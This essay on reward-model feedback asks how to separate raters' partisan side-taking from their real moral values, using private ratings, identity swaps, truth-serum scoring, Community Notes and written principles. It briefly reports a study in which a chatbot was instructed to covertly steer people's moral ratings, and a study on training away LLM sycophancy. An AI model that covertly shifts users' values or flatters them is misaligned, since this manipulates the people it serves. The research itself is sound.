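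The working sense of value isn't neutral between accounts of what it is to value something. An expressivist would say that a person who sincerely accepts a norm against lying but gives in to temptation values honesty, but the working sense excludes this case. It includes a smoker's craving for cigarettes, even if the smoker wishes to be rid of it. It also doesn't distinguish a concern for promises from a habit of imagining other people's approval.

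Leibo and colleagues mention a distinction that could improve it. People feel bound by some norms whatever anyone else thinks, and by other norms only while they expect people to follow them. We could ask whether a person would stand by a concern even if they expected everyone else to reject it. An early abolitionist would pass this test, and a rater who condemned the siblings only to match the majority would fail. The test can show that a value is a person's own but not that it is good, so a fanatic might also pass.

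## How could feedback be collected so as to tell sides from values?

A rater who would still blame Ben after learning that everyone else excused him isn't just following the crowd. An ordinary label doesn't show whether a rater would do this, but researchers can collect labels in ways that give some indication. They can change one influence on a verdict at a time, such as who will see it. They can also ask for a reason or a general rule, which is more informative than a verdict.

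### Private and public ratings

The simplest comparison is to give the same story to two random groups of raters. Raters in one group answer in private, while those in the other know that their answers will appear next to their names. The groups judge the same act and have similar raters, so any difference in their answers comes from being seen. Having an audience affects how people punish, which suggests it would affect these answers too, but developers don't seem to collect moral feedback this way.

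Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, provides the closest thing to a trial. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes. Only contributors can see a note until it wins enough support to appear publicly under the post. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied 35 million ratings of 437,396 notes in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. After a note went public, its ratings rose among contributors who shared its author's views and fell among those with opposing views. Of the 43,782 notes that went public, 30.2% later lost that status and disappeared from public view.

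This fits the idea that people take sides more when more is at stake in public. But displaying a note does not make its ratings public. It also attracts new raters and gives opponents a reason to vote the note down, so raters' concern about being seen may have played no part.

Raters can judge as if they had an audience even when their ratings are private, as Jordan and Rand's experiments with anonymous participants suggest. If private and public verdicts matched, raters might be indifferent to an audience, or they might imagine one even in private.

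### Identity swaps for raters

Changing the identities of the people involved while keeping the act fixed isolates the effect of whose side they are on. Each rater should see only one version. Suppose a group of raters who support the same political party judge something Ben did. Half of them read that Ben supports their party, and half read that he supports its rival. If 50% of the first half and 70% of the second condemn him, the gap is 0.85 in log-odds, the scale of reward-model scores.

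Loyalty may not explain all of that gap, because the swap also changes what raters expect from one another. If they correctly expect 50% and 70%, and the pull to agree (b) is 1, the change in expectations accounts for 0.4 and the tie to Ben's side accounts for the remaining 0.45.

Researchers also need to know which side each rater is on, because opposite loyalties can otherwise cancel out. Swapping the people in a case can change the act itself. A promise to a sister may create stronger duties than a promise to a flatmate, so someone who judges the two differently isn't necessarily taking sides.

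The punishment experiments by Loustau and colleagues were swaps of this kind. Much larger sets exist for testing models. Alizadeh and colleagues used 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 identities, such as "women have the right to equal pay". Human raters could judge the same statements, but few people would openly deny a right to a named group. They would be more likely to show partiality when judging a messy dispute between flatmates.

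Swaps could also help developers decide which raters to trust. Developers could check whether a rater gives the same verdict on two disguised versions of one dispute, with the parties' sides reversed, instead of auditing raters against known facts as Ghasemi and Crowley propose. This would catch a partisan, but not a rater who impartially follows a bad convention.

### A verdict and a forecast

Developers could ask each rater to predict what share of the others will condemn Ben. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which uses such forecasts to reward honest answers. Raters earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and if their own forecast is accurate.

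The rule relies on people treating their own view as evidence of what others think. Someone who excuses Ben will tend to expect more people to excuse him than someone who blames him would. The group therefore tends to underestimate how common each person's real view is, so answering honestly is the best strategy.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives an answer's score as the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters say Ben was wrong and 40 say he wasn't, and, for simplicity, that all 100 predicted a split of 75 to 25.

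| Answer | Predicted | Actual | Score for answer | Score for forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben was wrong | 75% | 60% | -0.22 | -0.05 | -0.28 |
| Ben was not wrong | 25% | 40% | 0.47 | -0.05 | 0.42 |

The forecast score is 0.6 × ln(0.75/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.25/0.4), or about -0.05. A perfect forecast would score 0.

A related rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more raters gave than raters had predicted. Here that is "Ben was not wrong", although most raters said he was wrong. On a moral question, this result would suggest that more people excuse Ben than people think, but it wouldn't show that they are right to excuse him.

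Neither rule exposes a convention that everyone anticipates. If 96% of raters condemn an act that each of them mildly favours, and raters predict that 96% will condemn it, neither answer is more common than predicted, so both score 0. A rater who broke with the convention would gain nothing from the scoring and would still feel pressure to agree.

Forecasts alone can't measure that pull either. Raters who blame Ben will expect others to blame him even if they don't care about agreeing, because they use their own reaction as a guide. Measuring it still requires an experiment that changes what raters expect, for example by showing them different early tallies.

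Mytsyk and colleagues tried the truth serum on a language model. They sampled several answers to the same true-or-false question, each with a forecast of the others, and used the truth serum score as the training reward. After training, the model changed its answer under user pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But a simpler scoring rule without forecasts had much the same effect, and they suspect that the improvement comes from rewarding rare answers more. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the method would make human raters more honest about Ben.

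### Choices that cost something

In the working sense of value, a person values something only if they would give something up for it, so researchers could test whether raters do. Suppose raters judge Ben and then promise another participant to come back on Friday for a joint task. Before Friday, each privately receives a better-paid offer for the same hour. If those who condemned Ben break their own promise as often as those who excused him, the raters' verdicts are a poor guide to what they would give up to keep a promise.

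This test holds the verdict fixed and measures how much the rater will pay for what the verdict seems to express. The payment has to be private, because people also spend money to look good. The same sum means more to a poorer rater, and someone who gives in to the better offer may still sincerely accept the norm.

Even a private choice that requires a sacrifice can have several causes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing a career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Moral feedback usually consists of hypothetical choices, in which the rater gives up nothing. Choices that require a sacrifice would be most useful alongside the other methods, to check whether verdicts given under certain conditions predict what people do.

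### The same raters, later

Asking the same rater about the same case again separates lasting judgments from passing ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues had people choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and six pairs came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time on average. They changed more often on pairs with more trade-offs. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), used the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks, but with far fewer people.

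This instability affects training. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to some of each person's choices and tested it on that person's other choices. The error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for people who were stable in both. The figures for ordinary raters may be worse, since most of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions.

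Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations. Developers should disregard changes caused by fatigue, but they should prefer the later answers of someone who has thought the matter through.

Repeating questions also can't reveal a lasting convention or loyalty. It would be more informative to show raters two of their own answers that conflict and ask which they now stand by, and why. That would provide some of the missing evidence about how people correct themselves.

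### Asking for the consideration behind a choice

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values*, replace verdicts with a "moral graph". They tried it with 500 people chosen to represent the US population.

1. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as how to get a ten-year-old to do his homework.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its answer. If the participant offered a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves.
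3. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.
4. Participants read short stories, also by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one card's value to another's. They said whether the person had become wiser.
5. When a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second.

In the flatmates' case, one card might be about keeping one's word and another about making sure nobody is relying on a plan that has changed. If most people thought someone who moved from the first to the second had become wiser, the chatbot would give the second priority in such cases.

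The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. Most participants (89%) thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. People who started with slogans about abortion were as likely as others to feel that their card expressed what they cared about.

Asking raters what matters in a fixed question should reduce the influence of loyalty, because they would find it awkward to write "he's my friend" on a card. But the same awkwardness could lead them to hide their loyalty. Kurzban, and Tooby and Cosmides, expect people to present partisan claims as impartial principles, so giving a respectable reason isn't evidence that the reason produced the verdict. Researchers could check by changing the fact that the reason mentions. Suppose a rater blames Ben because "Anna was left with a bill". If that reason produced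 the verdict, removing the bill should soften it.

The interviewer is another possible source of error. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each story so that the change seemed like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result. Running the same stories in reverse would show how much participants were agreeing with the storyteller. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also gives reason for care, though its chatbot was instructed to steer people's moral ratings in a set direction without openly telling them to change. A neutral interviewer should have less effect, but it could still alter the values it is supposed to record.

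Another approach is to infer raters' values from their choices and let them correct the result. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment in which 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas. A model inferred how much each person cared about considerations such as moral integrity, social harmony and tradition, and described this in words that people could edit. A rater who saw "you put social harmony first" could object, which they can't do with a reward model. But they might also delete an accurate description because it was unflattering.

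### Statements that opposed groups accept

If loyalty distorts verdicts, developers could keep only what people on both sides endorse. Community Notes has done this since February 2022, when it stopped using majority rule. Its formula predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software estimates all of these from past ratings. The last term accounts for support that comes from one side, and the system displays a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40. For example, suppose the average and leniency are zero and each rater's position is either 1 or -1. A note with a helpfulness of 0.50 and a position of 0 gets 0.50 from everyone. A second note, with a helpfulness and position of 0.35 each, gets 0.70 from one side and 0 from the other. If 80% of raters are on the side that favors the second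 note, it has the higher average rating, 0.56, but the system displays only the first because the second's helpfulness is below 0.40.

In the label model, this removes much of the tie to a side (g), but not a convention that both sides follow, which the formula would count as helpfulness. If side-taking theory is right, rules that people accept across groups are the ones best suited to coordinating onlookers, so selecting for such agreement could favour side-taking over private values.

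Raters may also adapt to the new rule. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared ratings before and after the change. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The same pattern appeared among people active in both periods, although other changes on the platform could have contributed. New contributors also have to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus, which directly rewards them for guessing what others will say.

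Requiring broad agreement reduces coverage. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm was highly accurate when every rater judged every note, but with more realistic data it wrongly suppressed over 40% of helpful notes. A reward model trained only on moral statements that passed such a filter would have little training data on the disputes where people most need advice.

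The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, writes new statements instead of filtering existing ones. Members of a small group privately give their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A simulated election picks the winning statement, members criticise it, and the system revises it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study of 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards.

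Members don't talk to one another, which should reduce the pressure to say what sounds good. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. Common ground in this sense is closer to a norm than to a value. They also warn that participants could misstate their opinions to pull the group statement their way. Critics cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) object that the system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus.

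### Written principles

Developers can also have an AI model rate answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic introduced this method as Constitutional AI, and OpenAI publishes a comparable set of principles, the Model Spec. In Collective Constitutional AI (2023), members of the public supplied the principles by voting on one another's statements.

When people write a principle, they set the rule before anyone knows who will be in the dispute. The principle therefore isolates what they endorse in general, and they have little opportunity to favour Anna or Ben by name. They may still know which kinds of people the rule will benefit and choose it for that reason, much as the typists favoured the pay rule that suited them.

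People also negotiate written principles in public, so the theories apply to principles as much as to verdicts. DeScioli would expect factions to fight over the wording. A company writing for customers and regulators may choose principles that make it look responsible. Vague wording helps opposed groups agree, because each can later argue that the principle supports its side. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the public constitution for statements like "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". Edelman and colleagues also warn that political slogans can take over systems based on written values.

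The methods for testing verdicts also work for principles. Researchers could ask people in private whether they accept a principle, then have them apply it to disputes with the parties swapped. If people from opposed groups endorse a principle but apply it in opposite ways, they agree mostly on its wording.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Researchers could combine these methods in one experiment. They would write 200 short disputes and vary four things in each.

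| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Act | Broken promise with a loss; broken promise without a loss; loss without a broken promise; neither |
| Parties' group | The accused shares the rater's political party and the accuser doesn't; the reverse; no party mentioned |
| Audience | The other people judging the case all share the rater's party, or come from both parties |
| Privacy | The others will see the rater's name and verdict, or nobody will |

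This gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions of each dispute, or 9,600 in total. If 2,400 raters each judged 40 disputes, every version would receive ten verdicts and each of the 48 combinations would receive 2,000. Chance error would be about 2 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because the same raters and stories recur. Each rater's audience and privacy should stay the same, so that nobody doubts a promise of privacy. Raters would also predict the others' verdicts. Some would judge the same cases again two weeks later, and some would face the private offer to break a promise.

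The researchers would then train four reward models, one for each combination of audience and privacy. Each model would need the rater's party as an input. All four should start from the same language model, and the researchers should repeat the training with other starting models. They would then test the reward models on disputes about acts that were not in any model's training data.

| Account | Public-trained model compared with private-trained | Effect of swapping the parties' groups | Broken promise without a loss |
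|---|---|---|---|
| Side-taking | Follows shared rules more strictly, especially with a mixed audience | Small where both parties share the rule | Still condemned |
| Alliance | More partisan if the audience shared the rater's party | Large, even in private | Depends on whose ally broke it |
| Reputation | Closer to what the audience admires | Small with a mixed audience, larger with a partisan one | Condemned if the audience admires strictness |
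| Cooperation | Nearly the same | Small | Milder, unless it reveals an unreliable partner |

Side-taking and reputation would be the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict that an audience affects verdicts. To separate them, some raters could work in groups of eight that lose money if their verdicts are divided. Side-taking theory predicts that these raters will rely more on a shared rule, whereas people who only want to look good have less reason to change. The experiment would show what influences verdicts now, but it would not show why moral judgment evolved.

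Developers would benefit most from knowing how well each of the four reward models predicted which raters kept their own promises when doing so required a sacrifice. If the model trained on private ratings did much better than the others, private ratings would be the better source of feedback about values. If all four did badly, changing the audience for the ratings would not be enough to tell sides from values.

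No existing dataset seems to come close to this design. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 101 people judge six acts, such as stealing and lying to support someone, in 50 situations each. Their data cross act with context, but not with the parties' group, the audience or privacy. Loustau and colleagues crossed act with group in their experiments, but the people judging were victims and had no audience. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) covers far more data, with 18 million ratings by 733,750 people of notes on posts by Republicans and Democrats. But the two groups wrote different posts, notes were not randomly assigned to be displayed, and the raters judged whether a note was helpful, not whether anyone had done wrong.
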